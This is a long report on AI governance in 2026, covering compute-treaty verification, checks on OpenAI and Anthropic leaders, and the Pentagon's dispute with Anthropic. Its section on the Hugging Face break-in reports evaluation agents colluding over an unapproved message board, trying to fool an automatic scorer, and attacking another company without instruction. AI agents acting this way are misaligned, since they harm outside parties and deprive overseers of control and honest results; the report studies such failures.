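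*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines in the United States. Factories, buyers and storage sites register and accept inspections, and most other people notice little. The post estimates that the rules would make AI chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries and raise prices by a few percent. It adds that the Trump administration introduced several controls on chip buyers in January 2026, and that few people called them a threat to freedom.

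The comparison works for registers of chips but not for the content of conversations, because an inspector who counts pills learns nothing about what patients tell their doctors. A treaty could rely mainly on power use, network traffic and restricted links between chips. This would reveal less about users than reading their requests, but it might make cheating easier.

A commenter on the critical essay argued more generally that every plan to spread power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves. For example, they could adopt Plan A's inspections and drop its privacy rules, and it would be rational for them to do so. Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than one dictator. He also said that the plan would still work reasonably well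 with open-weight models and much more private use. If so, it would be safer to include both in the plan from the start than to trust governments to add them later.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. An advantage of their treaty is that its inspectors would have no superintelligence to misuse, but it would still give two governments, one of them a dictatorship, a veto over what researchers in every other country may do.

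### Hidden chips and unclear alarms

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections with chips that report their own location, and finds that inspections could start immediately if countries let foreigners into their data centres. MIRI's team expects on-chip controls that could withstand a hostile state to take two to five years. Cost is a smaller problem. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost at most 1% more.

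Finding all the chips would be harder. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, although the treaty's limit is 16. Police could use sales records and tips from staff to find smaller clusters, but only if the government wants to find them.

Even the 1.5% of chips missing under Plan A would amount to 240,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were running at the end of 2025. Anyone who could hide and connect them all could perform 10^24 operations, which the treaty forbids, in little more than an hour. But the power supply for such a site would be hard to hide, and scattered chips would work much more slowly. Kokotajlo's team calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a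 dangerous breakthrough, but that figure depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is the hardest part to forecast.

Governments that detect a possible violation may also disagree about whether one has happened. No instrument can show that an AI project has become dangerous in the way that radar can show missiles in the air, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. The critical essay argues that this makes kill switches less stabilising than nuclear deterrence. A leader might press one by mistake, or use an AI scare as an excuse to cripple a rival's economy. Plan A also has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before either side uses a kill switch. Kokotajlo accepted that his team might put more work into one, but thought that inspections and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without it. MIRI's treaty does better here because it at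 least provides for dispute resolution.

### Whether governments would agree

Many people inside the AI companies want governments to be able to slow AI development. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies.

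Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the petition asks for tools to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. That helps explain why so many people could sign it. The petition sets no limit on compute and leaves open who would decide when to use the tools. Altman wants governments to decide, according to Axios. The petition is good evidence that people close to the work fear losing control of its pace, but it does not show that they would accept MIRI's treaty, which would end much of their research.

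The two governments that matter most have shown no such interest, and neither welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. China may also doubt that it needs a deal. The critical essay puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. Kokotajlo replied that the side that is behind has more reason to want an agreement. If China catches up, the United States might want a deal more than China does.

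A willing president would also face obstacles at home. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate must consent to treaties. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American restraint to slow Chinese developers too, because they build heavily on American progress.

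Supporters of both plans hope that a crisis will change leaders' minds. *Introducing Plan A* quotes Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that a plausible plan must be ready when it comes. But an agreement becomes harder to verify each year as chips spread and algorithms improve. By the time the danger is obvious enough to persuade both governments, inspectors may no longer be able to enforce the limits. That is a good reason to develop inspection tools and start tracking chips now, which can be done without committing anyone to a halt.

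Other countries could act without waiting for the United States and China. Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized powers that would hold compute jointly but would not limit it. Its members would pool chips, researchers and data to train frontier models under collective control, as European countries pooled their efforts in Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster needed for it will cost $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

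Many of those 87 may work for American companies, so the partnership would have to hire them away. Compute is a bigger problem. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if each chip were worth three H100s, five sites of 100,000 chips would total 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone used in December 2025. Abecassis and colleagues answer that clever methods can make up for scale, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost.

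If they are right, the partnership would give its members more influence over any later treaty and models that no foreign government could switch off. It would also add another frontier developer to a race that MIRI's team wants to stop.

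## Have the checks on AI company leaders worked?

Governments have not agreed on any limit to computing power, so for now the leaders of a few companies decide how to use the largest supplies of it. A board can dismiss those leaders, a charter can tie them to a purpose, and shareholders can vote against them. Staff can leave, courts can impose penalties, and the public can hold leaders to their promises. People have tried each of these checks since 2023, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the evidence about the leaders' conduct is allegation, some of it repeated under oath, and courts have ruled on very little of it.

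### The board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned in less than a week. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, much of the company threatened to leave, and the vast majority of staff signed a letter supporting his return. Microsoft, a major investor, also intervened, and Altman had a brief stint there during the dispute, according to Fortune (2025).

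The board's legal position was very strong, because it ran the nonprofit that controlled all of OpenAI and had no duty to make money for investors. But it could not run the company without the staff, many of whom had a financial stake in it and could work elsewhere. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left with almost no employees. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman soon left the board.

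Some of the doubts about Sam Altman came from his closest colleagues at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for AGI, according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao cited in Fortune. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The reporters described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken it as proof that Altman could not be trusted with so important a job, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

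Witnesses in Musk v. Altman repeated many of these complaints under oath later that month and in May. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival xAI as part of SpaceX, accused Altman of turning a charity into a business. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on what the witnesses said.

The most serious evidence concerns an attempt to get round a safety check. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati also said Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his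 truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI, but he said he generally stepped aside where there might be a conflict of interest. Bret Taylor, the chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about those investments. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of "character assassination".

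Most of Altman's best-known accusers have something to gain, because Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Musk lead other AI companies. But Amodei took his notes while he was still at OpenAI, and Murati sent Altman a critical memo in 2022. Toner and McCauley, as far as is known, have no competing business. Altman's defenders work for OpenAI or, in Taylor's case, chair its board. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's dismissal, so he has no first-hand knowledge of whether Altman was candid with the previous board.

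The directors probably acted on a real concern that several senior people shared. But no court has found that Altman lied, and the story about the safety board depends on Murati's account.

### The charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its leaders later proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. They dropped that part of the plan in 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed them to do so. OpenAI then turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

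Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, which include the following:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that is within the company's own risk limits.
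- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. Within a year, the nonprofit must have a second director who doesn't either.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also keeps OpenAI's nonprofit in control. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the business, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

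The two attorneys general therefore constrained OpenAI's leaders by preventing the change those leaders had first wanted. It is less clear how well the new structure constrains them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was surely an attempt to do so, but the attempt failed, which supports Weissman's point.

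The clearest sign that a formal check on OpenAI's leaders has worked is the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee. He testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so they can't tell whether the company gave up anything it badly wanted.

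Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the conversion's critics, quotes this testimony in an audit of the conditions. The coalition found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named the second independent director, who was due by late October. It had added two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large OpenAI customer.

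The agreements may also change. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if the structure kept its shares from getting a good price.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Even an honest leader may not know what the company's machines are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it had not released. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat.

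The evaluator METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through an unapproved message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

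OpenAI missed a series of warnings. The dates below come from its own post-mortem, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes it, and from Not For Private Gain:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start communicating on an internal message board. A team notices that month but does not grasp what it means. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advise that stopping them is not required. |
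| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
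| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED. OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It also admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

The METR investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about the company's management. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions outside the agreed scope. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators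 had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

The case against OpenAI's management therefore rests mostly on the company's own report. That makes it fairly persuasive, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its failures. For at least a week, the people with full legal control over one of the world's largest stocks of compute did not know that part of it had been used in an attack on another company.

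It is unclear whether the nonprofit's safety committee knew about the earlier incidents. Its most concrete power, to halt a release, would not have helped with a model still in testing. It also has authority to review how OpenAI develops its models, but could use it only if someone told the committee what was going wrong.

In August OpenAI said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown. A short pause may have been enough to fix the worst problems, but OpenAI alone decided when the pause had been long enough.

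Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally ran them outside a sealed environment, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. Because several companies have had such failures, putting another company's leader in charge would probably not solve the problem.

### Shareholders' votes

Shareholders can usually replace a company's directors and, through them, its chief executive. At several of the largest AI companies they cannot, because the founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes together at Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes when it went public in June 2026.

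Meta's record suggests that its outside shareholders have had little power over its leaders. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Legal pressure eventually succeeded where shareholder votes had failed, but children were using the products throughout those years.

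An owner's opinions can also affect a model's answers. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, xAI's chatbot, was looking up Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. xAI confirmed this and changed the instructions. It said the model's reasoning had led it to search for xAI's or Musk's views, so his views influenced the answers even though he hadn't ordered it.

Earlier that year, xAI blamed employees acting without permission for two other changes. One was an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The other made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In the summer, Musk complained publicly that Grok was repeating the mainstream media and promised to fix it. xAI rewrote Grok's instructions, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. These events show how quickly a company can change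 what a widely used model says, but they don't prove that Musk ordered the change.

Anthropic has divided control in a more unusual way, between a trust and seven co-founders. Under the plans it filed in October 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the co-founders holds another, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The co-founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

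Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale left this structure in place. According to Financial Express, each founder sold about 3.4 million shares and kept roughly 3.2% of the ordinary stock, a stake that carries 1.6% of the total vote. Together with the special share, these stakes give the seven founders about 61% of the votes, although they own only about 22% of the ordinary stock.

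The founders' votes protect Anthropic's leaders from investors, which could help if investors demanded less caution. The trust, which is supposed to protect everyone else from those leaders, elects most of the board. Since a board can dismiss a chief executive, the trust could in principle remove Amodei. Nobody has that power over Zuckerberg. Control by seven founders is also less concentrated than Musk's control of SpaceX, though the seven left OpenAI together and two are siblings.

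There are several reasons to doubt that the trust would win a confrontation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from normal stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The founders also help elect the remaining directors. And staff who admire the founders might leave with them, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. The trust hasn't had a public dispute with Amodei, so nobody knows what would happen.

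In June, before the sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could also end the trust, according to Fortune. If that rule survives, and if the founders' special share counts in the vote, outside investors can no longer end it without the founders' support. That would protect the trust from outside investors but make it more dependent on the founders, whom it is meant to supervise.

The founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover. Even if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow public benefit rules. How strictly they did so would depend on whom the new holder had appointed.

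### Staff

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could defeat a board, because the company was worth little without them. They could in theory use the same power against a leader, but people who lose confidence in a leader have tended to leave a few at a time. The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati later started companies of their own. Their departures left Altman with fewer internal critics and more competitors. The added competition puts some pressure on him but also gives every company another reason to hurry.

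Resignations can still warn the public. In September 2026, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X that called for a pause before "superhuman" systems escaped their makers' control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies used his post to highlight their own safety work when they needed new investors. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in, although the timing alone doesn't show why he left.

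Several company leaders signed the July petition for tools to slow AI development, so it did little to test whether staff could restrain them. Staff have not yet threatened to leave over safety on the scale of the threat that brought Altman back.

### Courts

In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, asked for Altman's removal and for more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

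The lawsuit's outcome neither cleared nor condemned Altman, but the case forced people to answer questions under oath and made internal memos public, including Murati's criticism of the "constant panic" around OpenAI's projects. Kolter's account of the safety committee also came from the trial. Investors, regulators and future directors can use this evidence, even though it did not change who runs the company.

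A California case deals more directly with safety. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also says that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

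Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. Other laboratories do have the problem too, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

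If California wins, the court's orders will probably matter more than the fines. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI bodies named in the suit would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company worth $852 billion in May. The state could argue for a much higher count, and the profits it wants OpenAI to give up could be large. An order to monitor every test, enforced by a judge, would restrain OpenAI's leaders more than any promise they have made. But the order would come long after the attack, and AI may have changed a lot by then.

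### Published commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, the company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

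This is also Amodei's argument against stopping alone, and it is sound up to a point. But competitors were always likely to push ahead, and the promise was only useful if Anthropic would keep it when they did. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The post does not claim that the money caused the change, and the timing alone can't show that it did. The valuations do show how much more a pause would have cost by then.

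OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had some effect. When Astra, its next model, approached the "critical" level for hacking ability, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. But the framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached it. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it had said it would review the document at least once a year.

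In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's safety law and European rules. California can penalise the company for breaking this one. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, and it mostly leaves out models the company uses internally, such as the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker document of this kind. If a law punishes companies for breaking their promises but doesn't set a minimum, they have a reason to promise less.

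On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its main complaints include Anthropic's changes of policy. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

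Some of the charges are matters of record. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. That charge is harder to judge, because a company can seek changes to a bill it sincerely supports. Whether all this makes Anthropic unsafe depends on whether it is judged against its rivals' conduct or the size of the danger.

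Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin in October. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or favour, including its support for California's safety law, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its dispute with the Pentagon, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts this in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of those decisions.

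These decisions are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders sometimes put safety or principle ahead of profit. But the leaders made each decision themselves and could have decided otherwise. The promise to pause was supposed to remove their choice in one such case, but they were free to withdraw it.

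## Have governments used and supervised AI responsibly?

Governments may be able to set firmer limits on AI than companies, which can drop their safety promises when keeping them becomes expensive. But governments also buy and use AI, and they can turn their authority against a company that displeases them. The United States government's longest fight with an AI company in 2026 was over what the military could do with Claude.

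### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to respect the terms.

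In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law was written before AI made new kinds of surveillance possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

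An overseas operation added to the mistrust when, according to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in it while talking to a defence software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but officials had begun to wonder whether Claude would work when they needed it.

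Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

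Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

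### How two courts could differ

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. In California it challenged one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. It challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because such cases go straight there under the second law.

Lin suspended the measures in the California case on 26 March. She wrote that no law supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, punished it without a prior hearing and misused the supply-chain law. The government won on some points, including a separation-of-powers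 claim, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws:

| | Law in the California case | Law in the Washington case |
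|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt that it did so "with noble intentions", but thought the law applied to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. The rulings are compatible on this point, because Anthropic could be a risk under the second law without being an adversary under the first.

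The evidence of risk was thin in both cases. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company cannot access a model after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government abandoned that claim, and that the D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and on past refusals. The government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic trains every new version and could still build in new refusals, so the worry had some basis. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and it did not explain in its case for the designation why those tests would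 miss such a change.

The two courts also reviewed different measures. The Washington case was only about excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin also reviewed the ban covering every federal agency and the order that contractors cut all commercial ties, which are much harder to justify as ways of protecting military computers.

The judges did disagree, however, about free speech. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. It found no link, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and won a large contract anyway. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the court's timeline, in which the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a January essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after he refused the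 contract term.

Lin asked whether speech had been a substantial motive, and required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that motive. She pointed out that Anthropic had held the same two limits throughout its work for the Pentagon without anyone calling the company a risk. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, and the Pentagon wrote in its memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

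The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon because it refused the contract term. Lin's account better explains why the government went so much further, since a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without telling thousands of other companies to stop dealing with that supplier.

### The dissent and the next appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" should mean something deceptive or hostile, like the sabotage and malicious tampering listed just before it. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion,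 so she did not address the free-speech question.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk because it might "deny" the government access. So could any developer that sends out updates. An official must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over reviewing Claude's uses one by one. If courts defer that much, these conditions will give suppliers little protection.

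Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. The company argues in its petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

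The exclusion stays in force in the meantime. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*.

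### Did a company overrule the government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In his view, elected leaders and the law decide what soldiers may do, and a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that no private company would now insert its opinions "in the chain of command".

In February, Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch. The accusation would be serious if the few companies able to build frontier models all refused the same lawful use, because they would then have made national policy without an election.

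However, Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If so, a company executive could have been making decisions about a military operation as it unfolded, which is closer to the veto Hegseth described. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Even so, a fixed rule in a contract is easier to defend than one that depends on reaching someone at the company by phone.

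Anthropic's supporters think the government punished a supplier for saying no. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. But the D.C. Circuit cited reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

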